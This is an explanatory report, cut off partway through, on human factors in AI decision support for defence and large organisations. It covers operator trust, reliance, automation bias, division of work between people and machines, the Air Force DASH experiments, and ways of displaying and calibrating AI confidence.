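# Interface design for AI systems in defence and large organisations: trust, workload and operator error

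## How people rely on machine advice, and the errors that follow

Interface design for AI systems is a branch of human factors engineering, the discipline that fits equipment and tasks to the people who work with them. It deals with what software displays to people, what it requires them to do and when it interrupts them. Armed forces, hospitals and large companies now build AI into decision support systems, which give a person information, assessments or recommendations for a decision. The operator is the person who uses such a system to do a job and acts on its output or overrides it. Many of the field's ideas predate current AI and come from studies of autopilots, ships' navigation systems and factory controllers, whose operators made similar mistakes decades ago to those that operators of AI systems make now.

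Suppose an analyst in an air operations centre is watching a radar display when a new track appears, which the software labels "civil airliner". The analyst can see the track's speed, height and course, and has perhaps a minute to enter a classification that other people will act on. The label is either right or wrong, and the analyst either accepts it or enters "military aircraft" instead, so there are four possible outcomes.

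| | Analyst accepts the label | Analyst rejects the label |
|---|---|---|
| **Label right** | The airliner goes down as an airliner | An airliner goes down as a military aircraft |
| **Label wrong** | A military aircraft goes down as an airliner | The analyst catches the machine's error |

How often an operator accepts the software's advice is a poor guide to how many final decisions are correct. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) work through a case in which the software is right seven times in ten and the operator accepts its advice seven times in ten. If the operator accepts exactly the seven right recommendations, every final decision is correct. If the operator accepts all three wrong ones and rejects three right ones, only 40 per cent are correct. An operator who cannot tell good advice from bad, and accepts 70 per cent of it at random, can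 expect to be right 58 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for the software alone.

### Trust, reliance and compliance

The vocabulary for these errors dates from 1997, when Parasuraman and Riley classified the ways people deal with automation. Use is voluntarily switching automation on or off. Misuse is relying on it too much, which leads operators to monitor or decide badly. Disuse is neglecting automation that could help, and they attributed much of it to false alarms. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a function without considering how this affects the operator's performance.

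Seven years later, Lee and See's *Trust in automation* examined what leads people to misuse or disuse automation, and attributed much of it to trust. They define trust as an attitude, the operator's belief that the system will help when the outcome is uncertain and the operator has something to lose. They distinguish it from reliance, which is the behaviour of letting the system's output, or lack of output, determine what one does. Whether trust leads to reliance depends on the operator's intentions and the circumstances of the job. An analyst may trust a classifier but not consult it because opening it takes longer than the track allows. Another may distrust it but accept its label because four more tracks are waiting. Self-confidence also matters. Lee and See describe a study of a car navigation aid in which errors reduced trust in the aid, and use of it, more among drivers in a familiar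 city than among those in an unfamiliar one.

What people say about relying on an AI system only partly matches what they do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' stated reliance on an AI system correlated only moderately with how often they followed its advice (r = 0.425), accounting for about 18 per cent of the variation. In *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026) reviewed six studies and concluded that when reported trust falls, reliance does not reliably fall to match. In the clearest case, an experiment, the AI's errors reduced people's trust ratings more than their use of its advice. Six studies are not many, and most of them did not measure behaviour after an error. Still, operators saying in a survey that they trust a system less is poor evidence that they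 have started checking its work.

Suppose the analyst's software also sounds a tone when a track leaves its filed route. *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Meyer, 2004) separates two responses to such a system, compliance and reliance. Compliance is acting when the tone sounds. Reliance is the tendency to refrain from action as long as no alert comes, as *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning* (Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler) defines it. Researchers who study AI advice use "reliance" more broadly, for following any recommendation.

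An alerting system is correct when it alerts to a real event (a hit) or stays silent when there is none (a correct rejection). It is wrong when it fails to alert to a real event (a miss) or alerts when there is none (a false alarm). How often an operator encounters each outcome depends partly on the designers' choices and partly on how rare the event is.

*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) reports that false alarms reduced both compliance with an aid's alarms and reliance on its silence, while misses appeared to reduce only reliance. In the experiment, 32 students steadied a drifting ball with a joystick while watching a deliberately awkward gauge for system failures. One group had no aid, and another had a perfect one. A third group's aid missed 32 of 40 failures. The last group's aid caught every failure but also sounded in 32 of the 40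 trials without one. Even when nothing failed and the aid stayed silent, students with the false-alarm-prone aid steered worse than those with the perfect one, which suggests that they were watching the gauge anyway. They were also worse at telling real failures from normal readings than students whose aid missed failures. With only eight students per group and such extreme error rates, the study is a poor guide to the size of the effect in a command post. The direction of the effect is more useful. It suggests that a design team that accepts more false alarms to avoid misses may also weaken operators' trust in the aid's silence.

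### Automation bias, algorithm aversion and workload

Automation bias means following wrong machine advice, or missing a problem because the machine did not report it. The first is an error of commission, as when an analyst enters "civil airliner" because the label reads that way, although the speed and course do not fit. The second is an error of omission, as when no tone sounds and the analyst fails to notice a track that has turned towards a defended area. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, give an operator's failure to react as their first example of over-reliance.

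Lee and See open with two accidents in which crews relied too heavily on automation. The navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, and the crew let the ship drift off course for at least a day before it ran aground. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take manual control even as it flew the aircraft into a crash. Both crews left the automation running, rather than accepting a bad recommendation on a screen. This kind of error is harder to prevent through interface design because the operator makes no explicit decision.

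Other tasks leave operators less attention for catching a machine's failures. Workload is the demand a task makes on an operator's limited time and attention, and checking a machine adds to it. In experiments reviewed by Lee and See, people who only monitored automation detected almost all its failures. People who also had other tasks detected fewer once the automation had proved reliable. Researchers suspected that inexperienced participants or unrealistically frequent faults explained the result, but it held when they repeated the work with experienced pilots and with rare faults.

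An operator who has three jobs and a machine that seldom fails may be right to check it seldom, weighing the time and attention a check takes against the chance of finding a fault. Even a sensible operator will then miss some failures. Lee and See allow for this more charitable explanation of missed failures alongside excessive trust. It matters when assigning blame, because a single missed failure is not evidence of automation bias unless we know how much checking the job allowed.

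Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, in which people reject machine advice that is right or better than their own judgement. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, links it to people's belief that they can decide well without advice and that the system's advice is inferior. Some paper-mill operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of their benefit. A system's past faults also contribute. According to Lee and See, an automated system's worst behaviour strongly affects trust, and a small unpredictable fault can reduce trust more than a large constant one, which operators learn to work around. Operators may also continue to distrust a system that starts badly after it improves, because they stop using it and so see less of its later success.

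### Calibrated trust

Calibrated trust lies between these errors. It rises and falls with how reliable the system is in the case at hand, and most of the difficulty is in matching trust to the particular case. Suppose the aircraft classifier is right 90 per cent of the time on large aircraft and 60 per cent on small drones, and that the two turn up equally often. An analyst who treats every label as 75 per cent reliable has the average right, but trusts the labels too little for large aircraft and too much for drones.

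Lee and See distinguish three properties of trust. Calibration, in their narrower sense, is the match between the level of trust and the system's capability. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes one level of capability from another, and the analyst in the example has none. Specificity is whether people trust a particular function at a particular time or the machine as a whole. Trust can be specific in practice. In experiments Lee and See review, when one automatic controller developed a fault, operators' trust in similar but independent controllers did not fall. How specific their trust can be depends on what the display shows, because operators can rarely observe the automation directly.

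In *Trusted Partners*, a study of the US military's plans for teaming people with intelligent machines, Konaev, Huang and Chahal (2021) warn that people who trust a capable system too little waste time and leave it idle, while those who trust a limited or untested system too much rely on it too heavily. They also found that few US military research programmes on autonomy or AI studied trust in these teams directly. Most of the effort went into technical features intended to "build trust into the system".

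### Counting the errors that advice repairs and creates

To separate good reliance from bad, one has to know what the operator would have done without the advice. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore ask people to answer first, then show them the advice, then let them answer again. They leave out the cases in which the first answer and the advice already agree, since nobody can tell from such a case whether the person relied on the machine or on themselves. Two measures cover the rest:

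- **Relative AI reliance (RAIR)** = cases in which the operator switched to the AI's right answer ÷ all cases in which the operator was first wrong and the AI right.
- **Relative self-reliance (RSR)** = cases in which the operator kept their own right answer ÷ all cases in which the operator was first right and the AI wrong.

Both run from 0 to 1, and an operator who always told good advice from bad would score 1 on each.

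Suppose a hypothetical analyst, A, classifies 100 tracks. In 70 of them, A's first answer matches the AI's, and A keeps it. In another 20, A is wrong at first and the AI is right. A switches to the AI's answer in 12 of these, so relative AI reliance (RAIR) is 12 ÷ 20 = 0.60. In the remaining 10, A is right at first and the AI is wrong. A keeps the right answer in 4 of these, so relative self-reliance (RSR) is 4 ÷ 10 = 0.40, and switches to the wrong one in 6. Overall, the advice corrects 12 errors and introduces 6.

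A manager who looked only at the agreement rate would see none of this. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines the agreement fraction as the share of all decisions that match the system's, and the switch fraction as the share of initial disagreements in which the person went over to the system's answer. For A these are 88 per cent (70 + 18 of 100) and 60 per cent (18 of 30). Analysts B and C, facing the same tracks with the same first answers, produce identical figures:

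| Analyst | RAIR | RSR | Errors repaired | Errors created | Agreement fraction | Switch fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.40 | 12 | 6 | 88% | 60% |
| B | 0.90 | 1.00 | 18 | 0 | 88% | 60% |
| C | 0.40 | 0.00 | 8 | 10 | 88% | 60% |

B uses the advice well, but C would have done better without it. Of the 30 disputed tracks, A would have got 10 right alone and gets 16 right with advice, so the system has helped. But the AI alone got 20 right. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only when the person and the AI together do better than either would alone, and by that standard A falls short.

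In their own experiment, which was similarly disappointing, the researchers asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, and analysed data from 199. When the AI gave advice without explanation, RAIR was 29.6 per cent and RSR 71.9 per cent. People who were wrong therefore ignored correct advice about seven times in ten. Some wariness was reasonable, because the researchers had chosen the reviews so that the advice was right only half the time and had not told participants how accurate the AI was, so the low RAIR may not show algorithm aversion. When the display also highlighted the words that had influenced the AI, RAIR rose to 38.9 per cent, a borderline significant result, and RSR did not change significantly. Average trust was nearly the same in the two groups, at 4.45 and 4.40 on a seven-point scale. Neither group met the standard of outperforming both the person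 and the AI alone.

RAIR and RSR can also move in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised RAIR compared with explanations based on the case's features, but lowered RSR by between 1.0 and 24.6 per cent compared with no explanation. The interval is wide, but reporting RAIR alone would have shown only an improvement.

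The method is hard to apply to many real systems because they show the advice at the same moment as the task, which leaves no independent first answer to record. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that asking for one may also anchor people to it. The participants are another weakness, since Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of their 22 experiments used lay people or crowd workers. A design team can use the two measures with some confidence, but it will need its own values because the published ones describe strangers judging hotel reviews.

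### Why more trust is the wrong goal

Lee and See's first recommendation to designers is to aim for "appropriate trust not greater trust". Trust is easy to raise without making the advice more accurate. They cite studies in which cool colours and a balanced layout raised people's trust in a website, and in which pilots were more inclined to follow an aid blindly when it included detailed pictures.

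Information that looks like evidence can make people rely more on advice without helping them detect its errors. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, had 240 people judge used-car prices with AI advice that combined an assessment of the photographs with an assessment of the specifications. When the two assessments agreed, participants who saw them separately followed the advice more, although the researchers had arranged for the AI to be right in 75 per cent of cases whether the assessments agreed or not. When the assessments conflicted, seeing the conflict made no difference, and the separate display did not improve detection of errors.

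Teaching operators to be suspicious of automation is no safer as a general aim. Lee and See report an experiment in which, when the automation's reliability stayed constant, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4 per cent of its failures, while low scorers detected 18.7 per cent. Lee and See tentatively suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what the machine can do.

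Accepting all of an AI's advice gives the best score if the AI is better than the operator on average and nobody can tell its wrong answers from its right ones. If Analyst A accepted every label, the advice would repair 20 errors and create 10, a net gain of 10 instead of 6. Schemmer and colleagues accept this reasoning where the AI's errors are truly random. It fails where the errors follow a pattern that an operator could learn to spot, such as a classifier's weakness on small drones. It also treats every error as equally serious, although mistaking an airliner for a military aircraft is plainly worse than many other errors. An analyst who accepts every label catches none of the machine's mistakes, so an organisation that wants every label accepted has little reason to put an analyst at the screen.

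## Dividing the work between operator and machine

Before drawing any screens, a design team has to decide what the analyst will do. It might let the software classify airliners on its own and send analysts only the unusual tracks, or it might have the software search and analysts judge what it finds. The team cannot choose sensibly between these options until it knows how analysts do the job now.

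### Studying the job first

User research usually begins with observation, because people describing their own work leave out what they do without thinking. Henley (2025) reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that the developers in a 2025 US Air Force experiment watched battle management crews work without machine help before they built anything.

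Observers rarely see the unusual cases, so they also interview operators about past incidents. The interviewer asks an analyst to pick one difficult track and establish the order of events. They then go through the events again, asking what the analyst noticed at each point, what they expected next and what they nearly did instead. An analyst might remember doubting the label "airliner" because the aircraft was descending where there was no airport. The team would learn from this to keep airports on the map beside the label, which they might never have learned by asking what features the analyst would like.

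Cognitive task analysis is a group of methods for describing the cues people look for in a job, the judgements they make and the knowledge they draw on. Roth, Klein and colleagues (2022), in *Methods and Measures to Evaluate Technologies that Influence Aviator Decision Making*, use it to work out what the pilots of the US Army's next helicopters will have to do. They divide the mental work into making sense of the situation, directing attention, managing workload, planning, and communicating with others. They also draw on field studies in which experts often recognised a situation as similar to one they remembered, checked whether the old solution would work again, and used it without comparing options. Software that ranks twenty options may therefore speed up a step that experienced operators skip, without helping them with the harder job of recognising what kind of situation they face.

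*Human System Integration in Future AI-Supported MUM-T Mission Management* (Thomas-Friedrich, Ernst and Friedrich, 2026), from the German Aerospace Center, describes the design of a cockpit display for a fighter pilot who directs several drones. The researchers interviewed German air force pilots, ran workshops with them, sat in on mission management courses and mapped the purposes and functions of the whole mission system. They found that planners still work with paper and pencil and keep plans simple so that people can keep track of them. A crew can switch plans in flight only if someone prepared the alternative beforehand. Replanning in the air is therefore an obvious task to automate. In the researchers' design, the software monitors measures such as risk and resources and proposes new plans when a measure goes out of bounds.

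Pilots who tried a mock-up liked the icons and progress bars that summarised each plan, but found the risk display too detailed and wanted tasks drawn on a map. They also wanted a quick way to add constraints, such as a no-fly zone. A team that had started from the planning algorithm could easily have treated quick entry of constraints as a minor feature.

Such research is harder when the users are a few dozen people with security clearances that the developers lack. The Air Force ran its experiments at an unclassified site in Las Vegas, partly so that allies could take part. But an unclassified scenario may omit the sensor or weapons data that make real cases difficult, so someone with clearance needs to repeat the important sessions on the real network. Former operators are easier to reach than serving ones, but they know the job as it was when they left. Roth and colleagues saved time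 by reusing earlier task analyses. A team that has six operators for one afternoon will learn more by going through incidents with them than by averaging six questionnaires.

In large organisations the buyer is often not the user. A procurement office or senior commander sees a demonstration, in which speed and the number of features stand out, while the operator has to do the extra typing. A contract can guarantee the developers time with operators before anyone fixes the requirements. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* describes an Air Force experiment in May 2026 in which developers sat directly behind the operators and changed the tools as they worked. The crews produced more and better plans in the second week, though by then they had also had a week's practice. When operators keep a private notebook or spreadsheet open beside a new system, it is one sign that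 the system was designed around the buyer's idea of the job.

### The four stages a machine can take over

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) gives designers a framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far. The framework divides a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do and acting. The machine can do more or less of the work at each stage.

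| Stage | Less automation | More automation |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering | The software displays every radar track | It hides tracks that it classes as irrelevant |
| Analysing | It plots speed and height against the filed route | It labels the track "civil airliner" |
| Deciding | It lists possible responses | It picks a response, which the analyst can veto |
| Acting | It drafts a radio warning for the analyst to send | It sends the warning |

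A team can set the level of automation separately for each stage. Software can do all of the analysis and leave the decision to people, as when it diagnoses a patient and a doctor chooses the treatment. Parasuraman and colleagues stress that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it. They judge a proposed division of work first by its effects on the operator's workload, situational awareness, complacency and skill, then by the automation's reliability and the consequences of a wrong action.

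A team can most easily hand over more control than it intended when it automates information gathering. An analyst may keep every decision, but if the software has already hidden forty tracks, hiding them amounts to a decision that they need no response, and a later approval step won't bring them back.

In military systems, the machine's share of the work usually ends just before a weapon is fired. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) tested a version of this division in which a computer located and identified the target and the pilot controlled weapon release. Tracking errors were higher when the pilot did everything by hand than under partial or full automation, and pilots responded faster on a monitoring task under partial automation than under full automation. The paper therefore recommends leaving weapon release to the pilot for performance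 reasons, apart from any legal or ethical ones.

### What happens when the automation fails

Automation that does more of a job usually improves results while it works, but can leave the operator worse off when it stops. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree has further to fall. The main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis by several of the same researchers, which combined 18 experiments comparing degrees of automation. For each experiment, they ranked the conditions by degree of automation and by outcome, then calculated how closely the two rankings matched. A figure of +1 means an outcome always rose with automation, and −1 means it always fell.

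| Outcome as automation increased | Experiments | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down and the operator took over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Felt workload | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |

These figures show how consistent the direction of the effects was, but give little information about their size in seconds or errors. The workload results were especially mixed. With more automation, perceived workload fell in six experiments, rose in two and did not change in four.

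Six of the experiments compared automation that only analysed information with automation that also selected an action. Across these, the correlation with routine performance rose to +0.68 and the correlation with performance after a breakdown reached −0.90. Most of the six did not test a complete breakdown, so the second figure rests on very few experiments. The researchers' explanation is still plausible. People keep track of a situation when they have to choose actions themselves, but if they have only watched a machine choose, they must reconstruct the situation when it breaks down. The researchers advise designers who worry about breakdowns to keep the operator involved in choosing and carrying out actions. They found no medium degree of automation that avoided the trade-off.

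Researchers disagree about whether any of this holds for experienced crews. Fourteen of the 18 experiments used students. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) report no such trade-offs among expert operators doing realistic control tasks in a full-scope simulator. In an earlier exchange, they had argued that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so laboratory results on degrees of automation predict little about them. Wickens and colleagues replied that the simulator study was not a proper test of the effect. A command post resembles the simulator more than a student laboratory, but one experiment without an effect is weak evidence that a crew will cope. A design team can test its own system by switching the automation off during an exercise and timing the recovery.

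Even where the trade-off is real, it need not rule out automation, but the comparison should multiply the chance of a failure by the harm it could do, rather than count only time. Suppose a classifier saves an analyst 30 seconds on each of 200 tracks a day, and once a month it fails and the crew takes ten minutes longer to recover than a crew that had always worked by hand. The classifier saves 100 minutes a day and loses ten minutes a month, so the case for it is overwhelming on time alone. But the one track that mattered could appear during those ten minutes, when the crew has no usable picture of the airspace.

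### Whether the pair beats the better of the two

Keeping a person involved in a decision helps only if that person improves it. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, with a small effect size of −0.23. Combinations showed losses on decision-making tasks and did better on creating content. Adding the AI helped when people outperformed it, but adding people made results worse when the AI was better.

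Analyst A in the previous section fits the losing pattern, having done better with advice than without it but worse than the AI alone. Someone who is worse than the machine overall is often a poor judge of when to overrule it. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and AI has become much more capable since. If the pattern still holds, then as machines improve there will be more jobs in which having a person check every case makes the results worse.

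One alternative is to divide the cases, so that either the software or the analyst assesses each track, but not both. The classifier described earlier is right on 90 per cent of large aircraft and 60 per cent of small drones. Suppose an analyst is right on 80 per cent of both. With equal numbers of each, the software alone would score 75 per cent and the analyst alone 80. If the software handled the large aircraft and the analyst handled the drones, together they would score 85 per cent. This requires a reliable way to sort the tracks first, because a drone that the software mistook for an airliner would never reach the analyst. The analyst would also get less practice at identifying large aircraft, which they would have to do if the software failed.

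If the operator and the AI are both to look at the same case, the team has to decide who goes first. When the operator goes first, the organisation gets an independent judgement, which lets it measure relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR). But this order takes longer, and the operator may cling to that first answer, as Schoeffer and colleagues warn. When the AI goes first, the operator starts from a draft, which is quicker, but omissions are harder to notice than errors in the draft. For example, an operator reading a draft plan can spot a tanker aircraft that arrives too late more easily than a better route that the plan leaves out.

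Answering before the machine does takes an operator seconds for a track label and much longer for a battle plan. If people take 19 minutes to write a plan and software takes one, having people write their own in every case would cancel most of the software's benefit. Having them do it in one case out of twenty adds an average of 57 seconds per plan and still gives the organisation some independent answers to compare. In the remaining cases, operators could state the goal and constraints before seeing a draft, which is close to what the German pilots asked for.

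### The US Air Force's experiments

The US Air Force has been testing such a division since April 2025 in a series called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In DASH 2, six companies and one Air Force team had two weeks to build software that picks the best available weapon for an identified target. According to Henley, who writes for an Air Force public affairs office, the software responded in under ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as crews working alone, with about the same accuracy.

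Two of the companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. A crew that gave each solution ten seconds would need 50 minutes for a single problem, so the crew must rely on the software to rank the options, and whoever writes the ranking rule makes much of the decision. The software's validity was also unsettled. In one case, changing a single algorithm would have raised it from 70 per cent to more than 90.

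DASH 3, with operators from the United States, Canada and Britain, tested a larger task, planning whole courses of action with routes, fuel, timing and supporting aircraft. The software produced plans in under a minute, while people typically took about 19 minutes. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that 97 per cent of the best system's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 per cent of the plans people made.

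The difference in speed is so large that doubts about the method hardly weaken it. The comparison of quality is much weaker, because it compares the best machine with the typical crew. The best crew may have scored far above 48 per cent and the typical machine far below 97, but Henley's article gives neither figure. It also gives no score for crews working with the software, which is how the Air Force intends to use it, so readers cannot tell whether the operators improved the plans, made them worse or just approved them. Staff entered weather effects such as closed airfields by hand, because the simulation could not fully model them.

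The article also does not describe what happened when the software failed. This omission matters because software that proposes whole plans goes beyond analysis to choosing actions, where the meta-analysis found the greatest risk. The organisers observed no hallucinations (false or irrelevant output from a language model), which is a good result for the software but means the crews had no such errors to catch.

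Operators' trust grew during DASH 3. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who began as a sceptic, said her trust had increased because some of the output provided "about 80% solutions" that gave the crew a foundation to build on. Her description suggests that she was still finding faults. Henley reports no test of whether operators' trust was calibrated, which would have required the Air Force to compare how they treated good and bad plans.

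In May, the 2026 series linked three previously separate functions in an event called MASH: identifying what crews could do about a target, matching weapons to it, and building the plan around the match. Captain Adam Sochia, an air battle manager, said that a week earlier one tasking had taken his team 50 minutes to an hour, and that with the tool they completed five or six. This is one crew's account, but Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, told DefenseScoop (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*) that initial trends matched the earlier gains in speed, though the data analysis was still under way.

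Linking tools also compounds their errors. If each of three tools is right 97 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right in about 91 per cent of cases (0.97³). At 90 per cent each, the figure falls to about 73 per cent. An operator who sees only the finished plan cannot easily tell which step went wrong, which is a reason to let people inspect the intermediate results.

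A further DASH followed in July 2026, with a Space Force officer leading the crew and rules of engagement that changed during the scenario. Its research lead, Elizabeth Frost, said the event showed that a well-designed team of people and machines can free up an operator's mental resources. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* gives no workload figures, but the organisers ran crews with and without the companies' software and measured each run as it happened. That is the right comparison for deciding how to divide the work, and publishing its results would be more useful than another figure for speed.

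### How many vehicles one operator can supervise

A division of work also has to fit into the operator's time. Suppose that a drone can fly safely for 120 seconds without attention and then needs 30 seconds of it. While the first drone flies alone, the operator has time to attend to 120 ÷ 30 = 4 others, so one operator can supervise five:

vehicles = safe neglect time ÷ attention time + 1 = 120/30 + 1 = 5

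With five drones, the operator has no spare time. Giving each drone 30 seconds of attention takes 150 seconds, so each one flies alone for exactly 120 seconds before its next turn.

Real operators also keep vehicles waiting. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added that waiting to the model. A drone waits while the operator works out what it is doing, while others are ahead of it in the queue, and while the operator has not yet noticed that it needs help. Adding 20 seconds of waiting to each turn gives:

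vehicles = safe neglect time ÷ (attention time + waiting time) + 1 = 120/50 + 1 = 3.4

The operator can therefore supervise three drones. A fourth would lengthen the cycle to 200 seconds and leave each drone unattended for 150 seconds, 30 longer than is safe. In Cummings and Mitchell's simulation, accounting for the time vehicles spend waiting for the operator reduced the predicted number one person could control by up to 67 per cent, and most of the delay came from operators losing track of the situation. A display that helps the operator notice trouble sooner may therefore add more capacity than one that speeds up entering commands.

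Thomas-Friedrich and colleagues plan for one fighter with four drones. If each drone's turn takes 50 seconds, every drone would have to fly safely alone for 150 seconds while the pilot deals with the other three. If flying the fighter also takes half the pilot's time, 30 seconds of attention takes a minute to give, and each turn lengthens to 80 seconds. With drones that can fly alone for 120 seconds, the pilot could then manage 120/80 + 1 = 2.5, or two drones.

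The formula assumes that the vehicles are alike and independent, and that they need help one at a time. Jamming that affects all four at once breaks the last assumption, and the fourth drone then waits 90 seconds before the pilot starts on it. For planning, the result is best read as an upper limit. Signs that a team has exceeded it include vehicles circling while they wait for instructions and an operator who has stopped checking one of them.

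One way past the limit is to command the group instead of each vehicle. The German pilots wanted drones to fly as autonomously as possible, and gave the example of an instruction to keep half of them within a set distance of the fighter. One such instruction replaces several separate ones, so each drone needs much less attention, but a mistake in it misdirects the whole group.

### Whether operators use the help they are given

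Even a sensible division of work fails if operators leave the automation off or switch it on at the wrong time. *Will airmen trust AI?* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the US Air Force will need new doctrine, training and permissions to make leaders and operators comfortable with AI agents. But how comfortable people are with automation may have little to do with how they use it. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) tested this in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* with 17 US Army aviators, who averaged nearly 2,200 flight hours.

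Each aviator completed four trials of about five minutes on a simulator with four simultaneous tasks: tracking a target, managing resources, monitoring systems and handling communications. They could hand any task to automation at any time, and the simulator prompted them to do so when their performance dropped. The automation was 70 per cent reliable in two trials and 90 per cent reliable in the other two.

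Task scores were 1.06 points higher for every additional 10 per cent of the time that the automation was on. Perceived workload did not fall (p = 0.957), and the researchers suggest that the aviators kept watching the automation while it worked. In contrast, *Impact of Automation*, by Balfe and colleagues, found that perceived workload in a complex control environment fell as automation increased, in both normal and disrupted conditions. An organisation that buys automation to cut staff should therefore measure workload with its own operators before it removes anyone.

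Neither the aviators' reported tendency to trust automation in general nor their reported trust in this system after each trial predicted how long they left it on, whether they switched it on unprompted or whether they accepted prompts. The kind of task mattered more. Aviators switched on automation unprompted in 59 of 68 cases for managing resources and 51 of 68 for tracking, compared with 25 for communications and 24 for monitoring systems. A design team could learn from these counts, but not from the trust questionnaire, which tasks people are keen to give up.

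The aviators also used the automation about equally at 70 and 90 per cent reliability. Their trust may have been poorly calibrated, or, with four tasks to manage, they may reasonably have preferred help that was right 70 per cent of the time to leaving a task undone. The five-minute trials also gave them little chance to learn the difference, and with only 17 participants the study could have missed a modest effect of reliability.

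Higher workload was associated with more compliance with prompts. Workload ratings averaged 20.8 where aviators accepted a prompt and 15.9 where they did not. Automation that aviators switched on themselves accounted for more of the total time that automation was on than automation they accepted from a prompt. Ranes and colleagues favour leaving operators in control and adding prompts that respond to workload. One risk is that a prompt triggered because an operator is falling behind arrives when they have the least time to consider whether the automation can do the job.

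## Showing how sure the system is

An analyst who accepts a label, or a pilot who hurriedly hands a task to the automation, is relying on the system to be right this time. The interface can show how likely that is. A design team can show this in at least six ways, which have very different requirements for the model.

| Display | Example | What it needs from the model |
|---|---|---|
| No confidence | "Civil airliner" | Nothing |
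| Overall accuracy | "Right 75% of the time" | Test results on cases like those the operator will meet |
| Figure per case | "Civil airliner, 90%" | A score for each case that matches how often such cases are right |
| Trend | A line that falls from 90% to 60% over a minute | Scores that stay comparable over time, or prompt news of which answers were right |
| Verbal hedge | "Probably a civil airliner" | A sound score for each case, and a fixed rule tying phrases to scores |
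| Unfamiliar-case flag | "Unlike the training data" | A separate measure of how far the case lies from the training data |

Showing no confidence score is defensible when the only scores available are unreliable. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025), a compilation of guidelines, advises designers to find out what their confidence values mean before deciding how to present them.

An overall accuracy figure is easy to produce, but it hides important differences in performance. The aircraft classifier's average of 75 per cent, for instance, hides its weakness on small drones. People also make poor use of such figures. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants learned that the AI had been right about 76 per cent of the time. They scored 37.0 per cent on their own and 49.8 per cent after seeing its answers, but could have expected about 76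 per cent by accepting all of them.

The figure may also come from the wrong test. *CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026) describes a chatbot for hiring, financial and legal tasks that kept a running estimate of its own trustworthiness. After 15 sessions, the researchers identified a fault in their design. The estimate started from a general benchmark score instead of evidence about the task at hand.

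A trend can mean two things. One is the model's confidence in a single case as new data arrive. The other is the system's track record, which Wilchek, Luther and Batarseh (2026), in *From Explainable AI to Human-Centered System Reliability*, calculate from what later evidence shows about its past reports:

reliability = confirmed reports ÷ (confirmed + contradicted + unclear reports)

To keep a track record, someone has to find out which reports were right, and in a command post they may find out late or never. A long record also changes slowly. If a classifier gets 900 of its first 1,000 labels right and jamming then makes the next ten wrong, its accuracy falls only from 90.0 to 89.1 per cent. A team that wants the display to reveal a sudden failure should therefore count only recent cases.

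The unfamiliar-case flag is needed because a confidence score often doesn't show that a case is unfamiliar. A classifier whose only categories are airliner, fighter and drone has to divide its confidence among those three, and may put 95 per cent on "airliner" when the object is a balloon. A later section on alert thresholds covers how unfamiliar a case must be before the flag appears.

### Checking that 90 per cent means 90 per cent

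A confidence figure is calibrated if cases marked 90 per cent turn out right nine times in ten. To check this, a team collects cases whose true answers it knows and which played no part in training the model. It sorts them into groups by stated confidence, then compares the average stated confidence in each group with the share that were right. Here is an invented result for 1,000 tracks:

| Stated confidence | Tracks | Average stated | Actually right | Gap |
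|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90–100% | 500 | 95% | 88% | 7 points |
| 70–89% | 300 | 80% | 75% | 5 points |
| 50–69% | 200 | 60% | 58% | 2 points |

The usual summary is the expected calibration error, which averages the gaps, weighted by the number of cases in each group:

0.5 × 7 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.2 × 2 = 5.4 percentage points

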